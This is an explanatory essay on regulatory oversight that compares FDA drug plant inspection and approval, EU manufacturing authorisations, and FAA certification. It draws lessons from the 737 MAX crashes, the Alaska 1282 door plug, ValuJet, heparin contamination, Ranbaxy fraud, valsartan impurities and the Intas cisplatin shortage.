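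The agency can place a foreign plant on an *import alert* without visiting it first. Staff can then detain the plant's products at the border without examining each shipment. Eglovitch notes that more than 60 percent of the plants that the FDA added to import alerts for quality reasons in fiscal year 2024 were added because of records requests. Among makers of non-sterile active ingredients, the most common reason was that the plant had failed to answer. RAPS's *FDA warns drugmakers for GMP and BIMO violations, records refusal* reports that the agency also sends warning letters over such failures, including one to a company in Brazil.

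The FDA has weaker powers over a plant inside the United States. It can detain suspect drugs for up to 30 days, but it can't order a company to recall most kinds of drug, and it has no manufacturing licence to suspend. If a company won't stop production voluntarily, the FDA has to go to court through the Department of Justice. A judge can order the seizure of adulterated drugs or issue an injunction that forbids the company to make more. Many companies settle by accepting a *consent decree*, a court order with agreed terms, as the generic drug maker Ranbaxy did in 2012.

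The agency can also withdraw a drug's approval because the plant is inadequate, but US law requires it first to give the company written notice, a reasonable time to fix the problem and an opportunity for a hearing. It must do this separately for each drug, so withdrawal is a clumsy way to deal with a plant that makes fifty drugs.

### Inspecting the evidence

The FDA also inspects some of the places where companies gather evidence. A large trial may run at hospitals and clinics around the world, and the agency typically inspects only a few, chosen by risk. Inspectors check whether the doctors followed the trial's plan, kept adequate records and protected the patients. Federal regulations in the eCFR allow the FDA to refuse to approve a drug if a trial broke the rules on consent or ethical review in a way that left patients inadequately protected. The agency can also refuse if an essential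 animal study broke the rules of good laboratory practice and the company cannot show that the results are still valid.

*A 7-Year Analysis of the U.S. FDA Good Clinical Practice Inspection Outcomes* (McGuire, Sellers and Muldowney, 2025) examined 2,836 routine inspections of trials from 2017 to 2023. Only 9, or 0.3 percent, ended in official action. Inspectors had recommended official action in 26 cases, but the headquarters staff who make the final decision chose a milder class in 18 of those. They may do so partly because they have to judge whether a violation affected patients' safety or the reliability of important data, and many violations don't.

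The 0.3 percent figure for trials and the 18 percent figure for plants are not a fair comparison of how well each is run. McGuire and colleagues, who work for the FDA, left out for-cause inspections, which they say produce most of the official actions. The agency normally announces routine trial inspections in advance, and each one covers a particular trial rather than everything the site does.

### Changes after approval

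Over the years a company sells the tablet, it will want to change the manufacturing process many times. In 1997 Congress told the FDA to sort these changes by how likely they are to harm the drug's quality in ways that matter for safety or effectiveness. The resulting rules are in section 314.70 of title 21.

| Potential for harm | When the company may sell the changed drug | Example |
|---|---|---|
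| Substantial | After the FDA approves the change | New inactive ingredients in the tablet |
| Moderate | 30 days after notifying the FDA, unless the agency objects | A new type of bottle that does not affect the drug's quality |
| Moderate, but suitable for faster action | As soon as the FDA receives the notice | An extra test that gives more assurance of quality |
| Minimal | At once, with a description in the next annual report | Replacing a machine with one of the same design |

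The company must assess the effects of any change before it sells the changed drug. It also makes the first judgment about which category the change belongs in. The FDA can disagree, and if it rejects a change the company has already made, it can order the company to stop selling the affected tablets. But the FDA may not learn of a change the company considers minimal until the annual report arrives, a weakness that aviation regulation shares.

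Under FDA guidance from 2004, a company needs approval before it moves drug production to a plant that the agency has never inspected for that kind of work, or that failed its most recent inspection for it. If the plant passed that inspection, 30 days' notice may be enough.

### When biologics needed two licences

For most of the twentieth century, the United States licensed the makers of some medicines. In 1901 thirteen children in St. Louis died after doctors gave them a diphtheria treatment made from the blood of a horse infected with tetanus. The next year Congress passed the Biologics Control Act, which required vaccines, serums and similar products sold across state lines to be made in licensed establishments.

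*Biologics*, medicines derived from living things, seemed to need manufacturing controls more than ordinary chemicals did. A chemist could analyze an aspirin tablet fairly completely, but nobody could fully describe a serum by testing it, so the government relied on controlling how companies made it. The Public Health Service Act of 1944 kept the establishment licence and also provided for product licences. A company then had to file two applications, one with evidence about the product and another describing the plant in detail, including its layout, equipment, and air and water systems.

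By the 1990s this arrangement was causing trouble for the new biotechnology industry. Each firm that did a significant part of the manufacturing generally needed its own licences, so a small company with a promising protein could not simply hire an experienced manufacturer, as one with a promising tablet could. Companies also had to keep both files up to date. Meanwhile, laboratories had become much better at analyzing proteins, which weakened the original argument for treating biologics differently.

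In 1996 the FDA dropped the establishment application for certain biotechnology products, such as therapeutic proteins made with recombinant DNA. It reasoned that a single application, GMP and inspections would protect patients well enough with less paperwork. In the Food and Drug Administration Modernization Act of 1997, Congress extended the change to all biologics and told the FDA to minimize the differences between its reviews of biologics and of other drugs. The agency completed the change with a 1999 rule that created the single *biologics license*.

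Even after the merger, a company seeking a biologics license must show that the facility meets standards designed to keep the product safe, pure and potent, and must consent to inspection. The FDA can still suspend or revoke the license if the plant falls short, a power it lacks over ordinary drug plants. It can also require a company to submit samples and test results from each batch of a vaccine and wait for the agency to release the batch. The history therefore supports sparing companies from filing the same information twice, but gives little support for regulating only the product. It also suggests that regulators have most reason to examine the maker closely when they can learn little about the product by testing it.

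### The European system

The European Union requires separate permissions for selling a medicine and for manufacturing it. Under Directive 2001/83/EC, a company needs a *marketing authorisation* to sell a medicine. The European Commission grants this for many new drugs, on the advice of the European Medicines Agency, and national authorities grant it for others. Anyone who makes medicines in the EU needs a *manufacturing authorisation* from the country where the plant is, even if the drugs are only for export.

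To get a manufacturing authorisation, a company must state what types of medicine it will make and where, and show that it has suitable premises, equipment and quality controls. The national authority inspects before deciding, and normally has 90 days to decide. One authorisation can cover many drugs, so a contract manufacturer can hold one without owning the rights to any medicine. If the plant no longer meets the conditions, the authority can suspend the authorisation without acting against each drug separately.

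The manufacturer must also have at least one *qualified person*, who certifies each batch before the company can sell it. This person normally needs a university degree in pharmacy, chemistry, medicine or a related subject, and at least two years of practical experience in testing medicines at an authorised manufacturer. Certification confirms that the company made and checked the batch in accordance with both GMP, which its manufacturing authorisation requires it to follow, and the drug's marketing authorisation.

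In the United States, the quality control unit releases batches, and the GMP rules do not require any single person to certify them. Executives there can still face criminal charges for a violation they had the authority to prevent, even if they did not know about it. In Europe, the qualified person who certifies a batch has a personal reason to refuse a doubtful one, because the authorities can suspend him or her for neglecting the job. But the qualified person is usually the manufacturer's employee or contractor, and may face the same pressure as the Boeing engineers who make findings for the FAA.

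Because EU countries cannot license a plant in India, the European company that imports the plant's tablets needs an authorisation instead, and the importer's own qualified person must certify each batch. The importer must normally retest each batch in the EU, unless an agreement between the EU and the exporting country waives this.

### PreCheck

The FDA has begun to review some American plants before a drug application depends on them. Otherwise, a company may spend years building a plant and learn only from a pre-approval inspection that the layout is wrong. An executive order in May 2025 directed the agency to make it easier to produce medicines in the United States, and the FDA launched its voluntary PreCheck pilot in February 2026. The FDA (2026) reports that it received more than 80 requests to take part in the first month. In June it chose seven companies, including Eli Lilly, Regeneron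 and Amneal. Each had to propose a new plant in the United States and commit to filing an application that relies on it.

In the first phase, FDA staff review the plant four times: when the company has an initial design, before construction, when it plans how to install equipment, and before production. They review the company's quality system as well as the building. The company collects the results in a confidential file called a *drug master file*. The agency normally reads such a file only when a drug application refers to it, but under PreCheck it reviews the file as the company builds the plant.

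In the second phase, the company applies for approval of a particular drug and refers to the file. It can use the same file for later drugs from the same plant, an approach the FDA calls "Qualify Once, Reference Many". This brings the American system a little closer to the European one, since the agency examines the plant apart from any single drug. But the company does not get a licence, only advice and perhaps a faster review. FDA staff may visit the plant during the first phase, but the agency does not count the visit as an inspection, so a plant can get through all four reviews and still fail a later inspection.

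## What accident investigations show about aviation's separate certificates

The FAA separately approves an aircraft's design, the factory that builds it and the airline that flies it, so after an accident investigators can ask which of these reviews should have caught the fault. The two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, which killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, came from a faulty design that the FAA had approved. The panel that blew out of Alaska Airlines flight 1282 in January 2024 came loose because of a mistake in Boeing's factory. ValuJet flight 592 crashed in 1996, killing all 110 people on board, because the airline was carrying dangerous cargo that its maintenance contractor had mislabelled.

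### The 737 MAX

Boeing gave the MAX larger engines than earlier 737s and mounted them farther forward. At a high *angle of attack*, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, their size and position made the nose tend to rise. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to counteract this. When a sensor showed too high an angle, MCAS tilted the horizontal part of the tail to push the nose down.

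The aircraft has two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. On both flights, that sensor gave a false high reading, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it. Lion Air flight 610 crashed 13 minutes after takeoff, killing 189 people, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed after six minutes, killing 157, according to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020). The FAA's (2021) review of the MAX's return to service listed the single sensor and the repeated commands as the first two safety issues.

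Boeing first designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed, with a limit of about 0.6 degrees on how far it could move the tail at a time. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds, where the tail has to move farther to have the same effect, and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. The FAA later asked a panel of specialists from its own staff, NASA and nine foreign regulators to review the approval. In the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), the panel's chair asked whether poor communication was partly why nobody had dealt with the consequences of the change to MCAS. According to Reuters, the panel found that the documents submitted to the FAA did not evaluate MCAS as "a complete and integrated function". According to AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019), it also found that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to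 assess Boeing's proposed certification work properly.

Boeing relied on pilots to deal with any malfunction, and assumed they would recognize the problem and respond within about four seconds. But in 2012 one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. Airline pilots were in a worse position than the test pilot, because Boeing had persuaded the FAA to leave MCAS out of their manuals. The false sensor reading also set off other alarms, and the international panel recommended that the FAA reconsider its standard reaction times for failures that cause several alarms at once.

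Delegation made these problems harder to catch. Some of the Boeing employees who made findings on the FAA's behalf knew about the test pilot's slow response, but the House investigators found no evidence that they told the agency. In 2013, one of these employees agreed with a plan to avoid describing MCAS to outsiders as a new function, a description that might have led to more scrutiny and more pilot training. Boeing had a financial reason to avoid the training because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training. According to Insurance Journal (2019), the international panel found signs that Boeing had put "undue pressures" on some of its delegated staff, and that the FAA had assigned too few specialists to the new design. In a 2021 agreement with the Department of Justice, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots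 had deceived the FAA about MCAS. Prosecutors charged only one of the pilots, and a jury acquitted him.

Design approval was the check that should have stopped MCAS, and the FAA largely followed its procedure. The MAX had to meet a mixture of standards, some dating from the first 737's approval in 1967. The panel concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the rule on changed designs, and that the rule worked for individual changes. But the rule did not require anyone to examine how all the changes would work together and with the crew in the finished aircraft.

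The FAA also had an earlier warning about Boeing as an organization. In 2015 it settled with Boeing over 13 investigations into alleged quality and certification lapses, and required the company to audit the unit to which the FAA had delegated certification work. Two years later the FAA approved the MAX, still relying heavily on that unit.

After the Lion Air crash, the FAA told pilots how to respond if the tail moved by itself. It estimated that the MAX fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if Boeing did not fix MCAS, but it let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. It grounded them three days after the second crash, when many other countries had already done so. The FAA had the power to ground the MAX all along, so the delay came from its judgment rather than a gap in the certificates.

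### The 2020 reform law

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act to address several of these failures. A manufacturer must tell the FAA about any system that can move the flight controls without a pilot's command. For critical systems, the FAA may not delegate a finding until it has reviewed the assumptions about how people will behave. The FAA must also approve the individual members of a company's delegated unit, and the law forbids supervisors from interfering with their work.

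The agency has carried out some of the law, including the provision that led to its 2024 rule on safety management systems. In February 2024, an expert panel ordered by Congress reported on Boeing's safety culture. It found a "disconnect" between senior managers and other employees, and the employees it interviewed doubted that Boeing's reporting systems would protect them from retaliation.

Congress had also said that from the end of 2022 the FAA could not approve an airliner without a modern crew-alerting system. Two new versions of the MAX were not ready in time, and Congress exempted them on condition that Boeing make other safety improvements. The FAA approved the smaller one, the MAX 7, in August 2026, after what the FAA (2026) called "almost a decade of extensive review". The agency did or directly reviewed much of the work on flight controls, human factors and crew alerts, and required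 changes to the flight-control software and the alerting system. This review was more thorough than the one MCAS first received. But the changed-product rule's exceptions for older designs were still in force in mid-2026, although Congress had told the FAA to reconsider the rule with foreign regulators.

### The Alaska Airlines door plug

On some 737s, Boeing closes an unneeded exit with a *door plug*, a panel about 29 inches wide and 59 inches high. Four bolts keep it from sliding upward and coming free. The plug on Alaska Airlines flight 1282 had none of these bolts when Boeing delivered the aircraft. It moved upward by fractions of an inch over about three months of flights, then tore away as the aircraft climbed through 14,830 feet. Seven passengers and a flight attendant had minor injuries. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent agency that investigates accidents,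 reconstructed the accident in *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025).

In September 2023, someone at Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington, opened the plug so that the fuselage supplier, Spirit AeroSystems, could repair nearby rivets. Boeing's procedures required a removal record, which would have included instructions for workers to put the bolts back and for an inspector to check them, but nobody made one. Only the door team was allowed to close the plug, but someone closed it the next evening, when nobody from that team was on duty. A photograph taken that evening shows no bolts in the three visible places. The following day an inspector signed off the area by checking the paperwork for the rivets, without looking at the aircraft. By then workers had installed the wall panels over the plug.

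The investigators never learned who had opened or closed the door plug. The one door-team member with long experience of plugs was on leave, and none of the others they interviewed had ever opened one. Boeing's instructions for removing parts were more than 50 pages long and listed more situations that didn't require a record than situations that did. The company had substantially revised them 11 times in ten years.

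The approved design was adequate with the bolts in place, so the failure was in the factory's quality system, which the production certificate is supposed to cover. The NTSB found that the probable cause was Boeing's failure to provide enough training, guidance and oversight. It named the FAA's ineffective surveillance and audit planning as a contributing cause.

In the year to September 2023, FAA inspectors completed 76 audits at Boeing's Renton plant and recorded 68 alleged violations, none of which specifically mentioned the parts-removal instructions. Yet 16 compliance cases since 2018 had involved those instructions, nine that Boeing disclosed and seven that the FAA raised. The FAA accepted each remedy Boeing proposed, but the problem continued. The FAA's audit-planning software did not link the cases, and the agency normally destroyed such records five years after closing a case. Boeing's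 main factories would always get the FAA's highest risk rating because of their size and output, so inspectors could not tell from the rating whether a factory was getting worse.

Boeing had also identified the problem through its safety management system. In June 2023, three months before someone opened the plug, the company began a risk review of parts removals, partly because of recurring trouble with the instructions. It was still working on the review when the accident happened. None of 15 managers, workers and contractors the NTSB interviewed about the system could explain what a safety management system was. The FAA had accepted Boeing's voluntary system in 2020, but none of the inspectors the NTSB interviewed had yet been trained to oversee one.

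### The cap on production

The day after the accident, the FAA grounded 737-9s with door plugs until they had been inspected. The order covered 171 aircraft. Airlines had inspected almost all of them by the end of January and found the bolts in place on every one.

The FAA also audited Boeing's 737 production line and found violations in manufacturing process control, parts handling and storage, and product control. That March, The New York Times reported that Boeing had failed 33 of 89 product audits. These results look much worse than those of the routine audits, but the difference may partly be because inspectors looked harder, since the FAA now had strong reasons to distrust the factory.

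On January 24, 2024, before it had the audit results, the FAA halted any expansion of MAX production, which held Boeing to 38 aircraft a month. *Boeing focused on production, not new orders at Farnborough Airshow* (Catchpole and Shepardson, 2026) called this limit unprecedented. Boeing had been building about 30 to 38 a month before the accident, so the cap mainly prevented growth. That still mattered because Boeing had built about 52 a month before the MAX crashes and wanted to return to that rate.

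In 2025 the FAA raised the limit to 42 a month. In May 2026 its administrator, Bryan Bedford, said the agency backed an increase to 47 (Shepardson, 2026, *FAA restores Boeing authority to certify 737 MAX, 787 planes*). By September the main obstacle seemed to be Boeing's own slow wing production, which was delaying its efforts to stabilize output at 47 (Airways, *Wing Output Slows Boeing's Bid to Stabilize 737 MAX*). The company now hopes to reach 52 a month in 2027 (CAPA, *Boeing targeting ramp up to 52 737 MAXs per month in 2027*).

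### Returning delegated authority

Separately from the cap, the FAA had taken over issuing airworthiness certificates for individual Boeing aircraft, for the MAX in 2019 after the crashes and for the 787 in 2022 because of production problems. In September 2025 it let Boeing resume issuing them, alternating weeks with the agency (FAA, 2025).

After eight months, the FAA (2026) reported "comparable production quality findings" whether it or the manufacturer issued the certificates. It returned full authority for both models on July 20, 2026, and said its inspectors would spend more time on earlier stages of production.

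Alternating weeks made the comparison fairly good, since neither Boeing nor the FAA could easily choose the better aircraft. But Boeing's staff knew that the FAA was watching, and eight months may be too short to reveal a rare fault. A final inspection also cannot find everything, whoever does it. Boeing had no authority to issue MAX certificates in 2023, so the FAA must have issued the one for the Alaska Airlines aircraft, whose empty bolt holes were hidden behind a wall panel. That case supports moving inspectors to earlier stages, but it shows little about whether Boeing's delegated staff would resist their managers in a serious dispute.

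The FAA still delegates other work to Boeing, and in May 2025 it renewed the company's overall authorization for three years. The evidence from the airworthiness certificates does not cover design findings, where delegation failed on the 737 MAX.

### ValuJet

ValuJet flight 592 caught fire shortly after leaving Miami in May 1996 and crashed in the Everglades. Its cargo included old oxygen generators, canisters that use a chemical reaction to produce oxygen for passengers' masks and become very hot. Workers at SabreTech, the airline's maintenance contractor, had removed the generators from other aircraft, packed them without the required safety caps and labelled them as empty, although many were not.

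The NTSB named three probable causes in 1997. SabreTech had failed to prepare and identify the generators properly, ValuJet had failed to supervise its contractor, and the FAA had failed to require smoke detectors and fire suppression in that type of cargo hold. The NTSB also criticized the FAA's monitoring of ValuJet's heavy maintenance and of SabreTech, which held its own FAA repair station certificate.

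The airline's certificate should have been the main safeguard, because an airline remains responsible for maintenance it pays someone else to do. Three months before the crash, FAA staff had suggested in an internal report that the agency consider recertifying ValuJet from the beginning. Better design standards might also have saved the aircraft. The FAA later required fire detection and suppression in cargo holds of this kind, which protects passengers even when an airline and its contractor both make mistakes.

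### Restricting one part at a time

After each case the FAA restricted some activities and allowed others to continue.

| Case | What the FAA restricted | What could continue |
|---|---|---|
| 737 MAX crashes | All MAX flights | Production of the MAX, and flights by older 737s |
| Alaska Airlines flight 1282 | Flights by 171 aircraft until inspection, then growth in MAX output | Flights by inspected aircraft, and production up to the cap |
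| ValuJet flight 592 | ValuJet's flights, which stopped for about three months | Flights by other airlines with the same type of aircraft |

The FAA could therefore limit production without withdrawing the design approval, and ground a design without closing the factory. It grounded the MAX with an emergency order and limited output by refusing to approve an expansion, so it did not have to suspend the MAX's type certificate or Boeing's production certificate. A regulator with a single combined permit could do the same if the law let it set separate conditions for the design and the factory. A regulator needs several sanctions milder than closing the company, and the FDA often lacks these for American drug plants.

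In practice, though, a sanction against one part of a company affects the others. Boeing kept building and storing MAX aircraft during the grounding, but it reduced production in 2019 and stopped for several months in 2020. The NTSB found that Boeing lost many experienced workers because of the cuts after the crashes and then the pandemic. When Boeing increased production in 2022, it hired many people who had never worked in manufacturing, without formally assessing the risks. The grounding was justified, but it may have helped create the conditions for the door plug accident by shrinking the workforce.

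A change under one certificate can also address a failure under another. After the door plug came off, Boeing designed extra devices to hold it in place and cords that would leave any removed bolts hanging in view. The NTSB recommended that the FAA require them on existing aircraft once the FAA approves the design. Boeing had made the mistake in production, but these design changes would make the same mistake easier to see and less dangerous.

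### Separate faults or one company

These cases can support separate certificates. Investigators traced the MAX crashes mainly to a flawed design and the door plug blowout to poor control in the factory. The FAA could fix the first problem by requiring new software and the second by inspecting more closely and capping production. It would have gained little by treating them as the same problem.

But both faults came from Boeing. If its managers put speed ahead of safety, the engineers who design an aircraft, the delegated staff who check the design and the mechanics who build it could all do worse work, and the two checks would tend to fail together. The House committee blamed the MAX crashes partly on production pressures and a "culture of concealment". NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy said in *Boeing's Inadequate 'Training, Guidance and Oversight' Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout* (2025) that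 the deficiencies behind the missing bolts could just as easily have led to other manufacturing faults.

The evidence that culture caused the door plug accident is weaker. Several production workers told the NTSB about pressure to meet deadlines, but most did not consider it excessive, and none said they were pressed to do work beyond their abilities. Some feared reprisals for raising concerns, while others trusted their managers. The NTSB planned a wider survey, but a strike stopped production for seven weeks in 2024, and the board decided the answers would no longer reflect conditions in 2023. It concluded it could not assess Boeing's safety culture. Bad instructions and inexperienced workers are enough to explain the missing bolts, although a company with a better culture might have fixed both sooner.

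The FAA was also involved in every case. It had too few specialists working on the MAX's new design, and five inspectors for the whole 737 production program when Boeing built the Alaska Airlines aircraft. If the agency is short-staffed and relies on what the company tells it, adding another certificate may just give the same inspectors more work. For the MAX, the most useful additional check would probably have been one that protected delegated engineers from their managers. For the door plug, the FAA already had enough authority over the factory, but it needed to notice that Boeing's remedies were not working.

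Accident reports also leave out the faults that reviewers and auditors caught in time. When the international panel reviewed the MAX, airliners worldwide had about one fatal crash per 2.5 to 3 million flights, and only one passenger had died in a US airline accident in more than ten years. Separate certificates may partly explain this record, but so may better engines, pilot training and air traffic control.

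Investigators also work with hindsight. Sixteen compliance cases about one set of instructions look like an obvious warning once a panel has fallen off an aircraft. Judging whether the FAA should have acted on them beforehand would require knowing how many other Boeing procedures had a similar history and never caused an accident.

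## What contamination and fraud cases show about drug approval and inspection

A faulty medicine can get past both the FDA's reviewers and its plant inspectors. In 2004 the agency looked up the wrong factory and so approved a new Chinese source of the blood thinner heparin without inspecting the plant. The Indian company Ranbaxy gave the agency false data for years. A Chinese maker of the blood-pressure drug valsartan changed its process, which created an impurity nobody was testing for. At Intas, another Indian company, inspectors did find serious violations, and American hospitals then ran short of cancer drugs.

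### Heparin

Most heparin comes from pig intestines. In China, small workshops extract the crude drug, consolidators mix batches from many workshops, and factories refine the mixture into the active ingredient. In January 2008 American clinics reported severe allergic reactions in dialysis patients. Investigators traced them to heparin from Baxter, which made about half the US supply, according to GAO's *Response to Heparin Contamination Helped Protect Public Health* (2010). Baxter's active ingredient came from Changzhou SPL, a joint venture between an American and a Chinese firm.

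Someone had mixed oversulfated chondroitin sulfate, a chemically altered dietary supplement, into the heparin. It cost about $20 a kilogram to make, compared with $2,000 for crude heparin, according to the House Subcommittee on Oversight and Investigations' *Staff Testimony* (2008). The FDA (2008) found that it made up roughly 5 to 20 percent of some samples. Nobody has established who added it, though the agency believes the motive was money. Chinese officials denied that the contamination happened in China and would not let the FDA run a criminal investigation there.

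The standard test measured how well a sample slowed clotting. *Tools for the Quality Control of Pharmaceutical Heparin* (Devlin, Mycroft-West and colleagues, 2019) explains that the test relied on contaminated batches being weaker than pure ones. The adulterant also slows clotting, so contaminated batches passed.

When Baxter asked in 2004 to switch from a plant in Wisconsin to a new one in Changzhou, the FDA's policy was to inspect the new plant, or rely on a recent inspection, before approving it. An FDA chemist picked "Changzhou Pharmaceutical" from a menu instead of "Changzhou SPL Pharmaceutical". He entered the correct file numbers, but the software did not compare them with the name. Inspectors had visited Changzhou Pharmaceutical in 2002, when it was making a diuretic and an antibiotic, so an official decided that no new inspection was needed.

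Baxter knew that the FDA had never inspected its supplier. Baxter's own auditors visited the supplier's plant in September 2007, and the problems they raised were officially settled the following February. The FDA inspected the plant within days of that and found that it could not show its process removed impurities and had no adequate way of evaluating its suppliers of crude heparin. The inspection led the agency to block the plant's exports.

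An earlier inspection might not have prevented the contamination. Janet Woodcock, who ran the FDA's drug center, told the subcommittee that it probably would not have, because the contamination seems to have begun long after 2004 and involved 12 Chinese companies. The House staff agreed that inspectors in 2004 could not have found the adulterant, but thought they might have found other serious deficiencies. Woodcock had an interest in defending her agency, but the earliest contaminated heparin that firms found in retained samples dates from May 2006, which supports her account. FDA officials told reporters that APP, the other large American supplier, used a Chinese plant that had passed an FDA inspection (FDA 2008). The agency concluded that APP's American heparin was clean, but other countries had found contamination associated with APP's main supplier.

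A better product test was therefore the more direct remedy. In March 2008 the FDA published two methods that could detect the adulterant, and the US Pharmacopeia, which sets official drug standards, adopted them that June. One uses nuclear magnetic resonance to examine the sample's chemical structure and can detect the adulterant at about 0.5 percent. The FDA (2013) later recommended that manufacturers also confirm which species each lot of crude heparin came from. Devlin and colleagues warn that a test designed to detect one adulterant may miss another.

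The FDA also increased its inspections. It had visited no Chinese heparin firms in the 20 months before the crisis, and made 14 visits to 11 firms over the next two years. Two consolidators refused full access, and one of them kept inspectors out of its laboratory and records. The FDA still classified both visits as "no action indicated", its best result. FDA officials told GAO that a refusal was not generally enough to justify detaining a firm's products. In 2012 Congress changed the law so that drugs from a plant that refuses inspection are considered adulterated.

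### Ranbaxy

Dinesh Thakur, a chemical engineer, joined Ranbaxy in 2003 and discovered that it was selling adulterated drugs in the United States. He reported the company to the FDA in 2005 and helped with the investigation for eight years, according to his statement to the Senate aging committee, *Testimony of Dinesh S Thakur* (Thakur, 2026). He later received about $48 million as a whistleblower and now campaigns for stricter drug regulation.

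A company checks how a drug ages by testing stored samples at intervals, for example after three, six and nine months. Ranbaxy often ran these tests on the same day or within a few days of each other, according to the US government's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction* (2012). The company also sent the FDA manufacturing records with the signatures of employees who were not in the plant on the dates shown. Some of its results were not based on any test samples, according to the US Department of Justice's *U.S. Files Consent Decree for Permanent Injunction Against Pharmaceutical Ranbaxy Laboratories*.

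Fraud of this kind can defeat both checks. A reviewer reads the results in the application, and an inspector compares them with the records at the plant. If employees have falsified those records too, the two will match. An inspector can still look for evidence the company did not prepare, such as a laboratory machine's log or the attendance sheets, but needs a reason to look that hard. At Ranbaxy, an employee gave inspectors a reason, and when they visited two of the company's Indian plants in February 2006, they found incomplete laboratory data at both.

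Even then, the two halves of the FDA did not work together. The agency sent a warning letter to the Paonta Sahib plant in June 2006. In February 2008 it tentatively approved a generic version of the heartburn drug Nexium that Ranbaxy planned to make there, according to FDA Law Blog's *Ranbaxy Sues FDA Over Stripped Tentative Approvals for Generic VALCYTE and NEXIUM*. (Tentative approval means that a generic drug meets the FDA's standards but cannot yet be sold because of patents or other exclusive rights.) The Nexium approval was one of five tentative approvals for the plants in the criminal case, according to the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Ranbaxy Laboratories, Ltd et al v. Burwell et al*.

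The FDA rescinded two of the approvals in 2014, and Ranbaxy sued. The judge ruled for the agency but called its failure to follow its own procedures "stunning", according to Outsourcing-Pharma's *FDA wins Ranbaxy ANDA approval suit as judge raises ‘grave concerns’* (2015). She also criticized Ranbaxy for taking more than a year to hand over audit reports. Here the inspectors had done their job, but the reviewers approved the drugs anyway.

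The FDA blocked imports of 30 Ranbaxy drugs in September 2008. Five months later it stopped its normal review of applications containing data from the company's Paonta Sahib facility (Karst 2009, *Ranbaxy's Manufacturing Woes Deepen; FDA Invokes AIP Against Paonta Sahib Facility*). In May 2013 Ranbaxy's American subsidiary pleaded guilty to seven felonies, three for adulterated drugs and four for false statements (Corporate Crime Reporter, *Ranbaxy Pleads Guilty*). The company paid $500 million.

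It is unclear how much harm patients suffered. In 2009 the FDA said it had no evidence that the drugs failed to meet its quality specifications, according to Rediff. This is only weakly reassuring, because the agency was still investigating and could not trust much of the company's data.

Fraud at one contractor can affect drugs from many companies. Thakur describes GVK, an Indian research firm that tested generic drugs for many manufacturers. After a whistleblower revealed fraud there, European authorities acted against more than 700 drugs approved on the firm's data. As far as Thakur knows, the FDA inspected the firm but took no action.

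### Valsartan

In July 2018, companies began recalling valsartan after the Chinese manufacturer Zhejiang Huahai found N-nitrosodimethylamine (NDMA), a probable human carcinogen, in its active ingredient. Huahai had changed its process in 2011 to raise yields and cut costs. The new process used sodium nitrite to destroy a leftover chemical, and a solvent that can break down into dimethylamine. Sodium nitrite and dimethylamine can react to form NDMA. The FDA estimated that if 8,000 people took the highest dose from affected batches every day for four years, there might be one extra case of cancer over their lifetimes.

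The rules on manufacturing changes already covered this situation. A new way of making an active ingredient needs the FDA's approval in advance if it may affect the drug's impurities, and the ingredient's maker must also tell the drug companies it supplies. But the rules work only if someone checks which impurities the new process could form. Huahai did not adequately consider whether its process could form impurities such as NDMA, and its routine tests were not designed to find NDMA.

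In August 2018 the FDA said that an inspection would not have revealed the NDMA contamination, because manufacturers weren't testing for NDMA and had no records of it. But in a warning letter to Huahai that November, the agency said that the company's own test charts going back to 2012 showed an unidentified peak where NDMA appears, and that Huahai traced the cause only after a customer complained in 2018. Huahai argued that predicting NDMA went beyond normal industry practice, and the FDA replied that this was no excuse.

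An inspector who asked about the unidentified peak or a reviewer who worked out the reaction from the list of chemicals might therefore have found the problem, but either would have needed unusual foresight. Laboratories later found NDMA or related impurities in drugs from other manufacturers, so the problem was not limited to one careless company.

### Intas and the cost of stopping a plant

In November 2022 FDA inspectors visited an Intas plant in the Indian state of Gujarat that made about half of the US supply of cisplatin, a cheap chemotherapy drug. They found bags of torn and shredded quality records, and learned that an employee had poured acid on some documents. The inspection worked as intended, but Intas then stopped production, and by February 2023 the United States had a shortage of cisplatin. Carboplatin, a common substitute, also ran short, and some hospitals rationed both.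 The FDA let a Chinese company import cisplatin that the agency had not approved for the American market, but the shortage lasted until mid-2024.

Thakur quotes a November 2023 warning letter in which the FDA accused Intas of an "egregious pattern of altering and recording defect counts". He compares it with a 2009 letter about Ranbaxy replacing a failed test result, and argues that little has changed at foreign plants. But the only 2009 Ranbaxy warning letter in the FDA's *Regulatory Actions Against Ranbaxy and Sun Pharma* concerns its plant in Gloversville, New York. The comparison suggests that the same kind of misconduct can recur, but it doesn't show that foreign plants are worse.

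When a bad plant supplies much of the market, the FDA has to weigh the danger of its drugs against the danger of having none. The agency also faced this problem in February 2008, when Baxter wanted to recall almost all its heparin. The FDA worked with the company to postpone the recall for about three weeks, until another supplier, APP, could serve nearly the whole country. Meanwhile, it advised doctors who had no alternative to give the lowest necessary dose slowly and watch patients closely. Delaying the recall was a reasonable gamble because APP could expand quickly, whereas no other maker of cisplatin could replace Intas in a few weeks.

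As a compromise, the FDA bans imports from a plant but exempts drugs that patients would otherwise go without. It therefore has to make separate decisions about products even when it is sanctioning the organization that makes them. Thakur cites an investigation by the news organization ProPublica, which reported that FDA officials had granted exemptions despite their own inspectors' warnings. ProPublica found more than 600 complaints in the agency's files about exempted drugs from three factories, describing about 70 hospitalizations and nine deaths.

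Complaints like these do not prove that the drugs caused the harm. With heparin, the FDA reviewed 94 reports of deaths and judged the drug a probable or likely cause in only three. Even in those, it couldn't tell whether the heparin was contaminated. To judge the exemptions fairly, one would also have to count the patients who would have suffered without the drugs.

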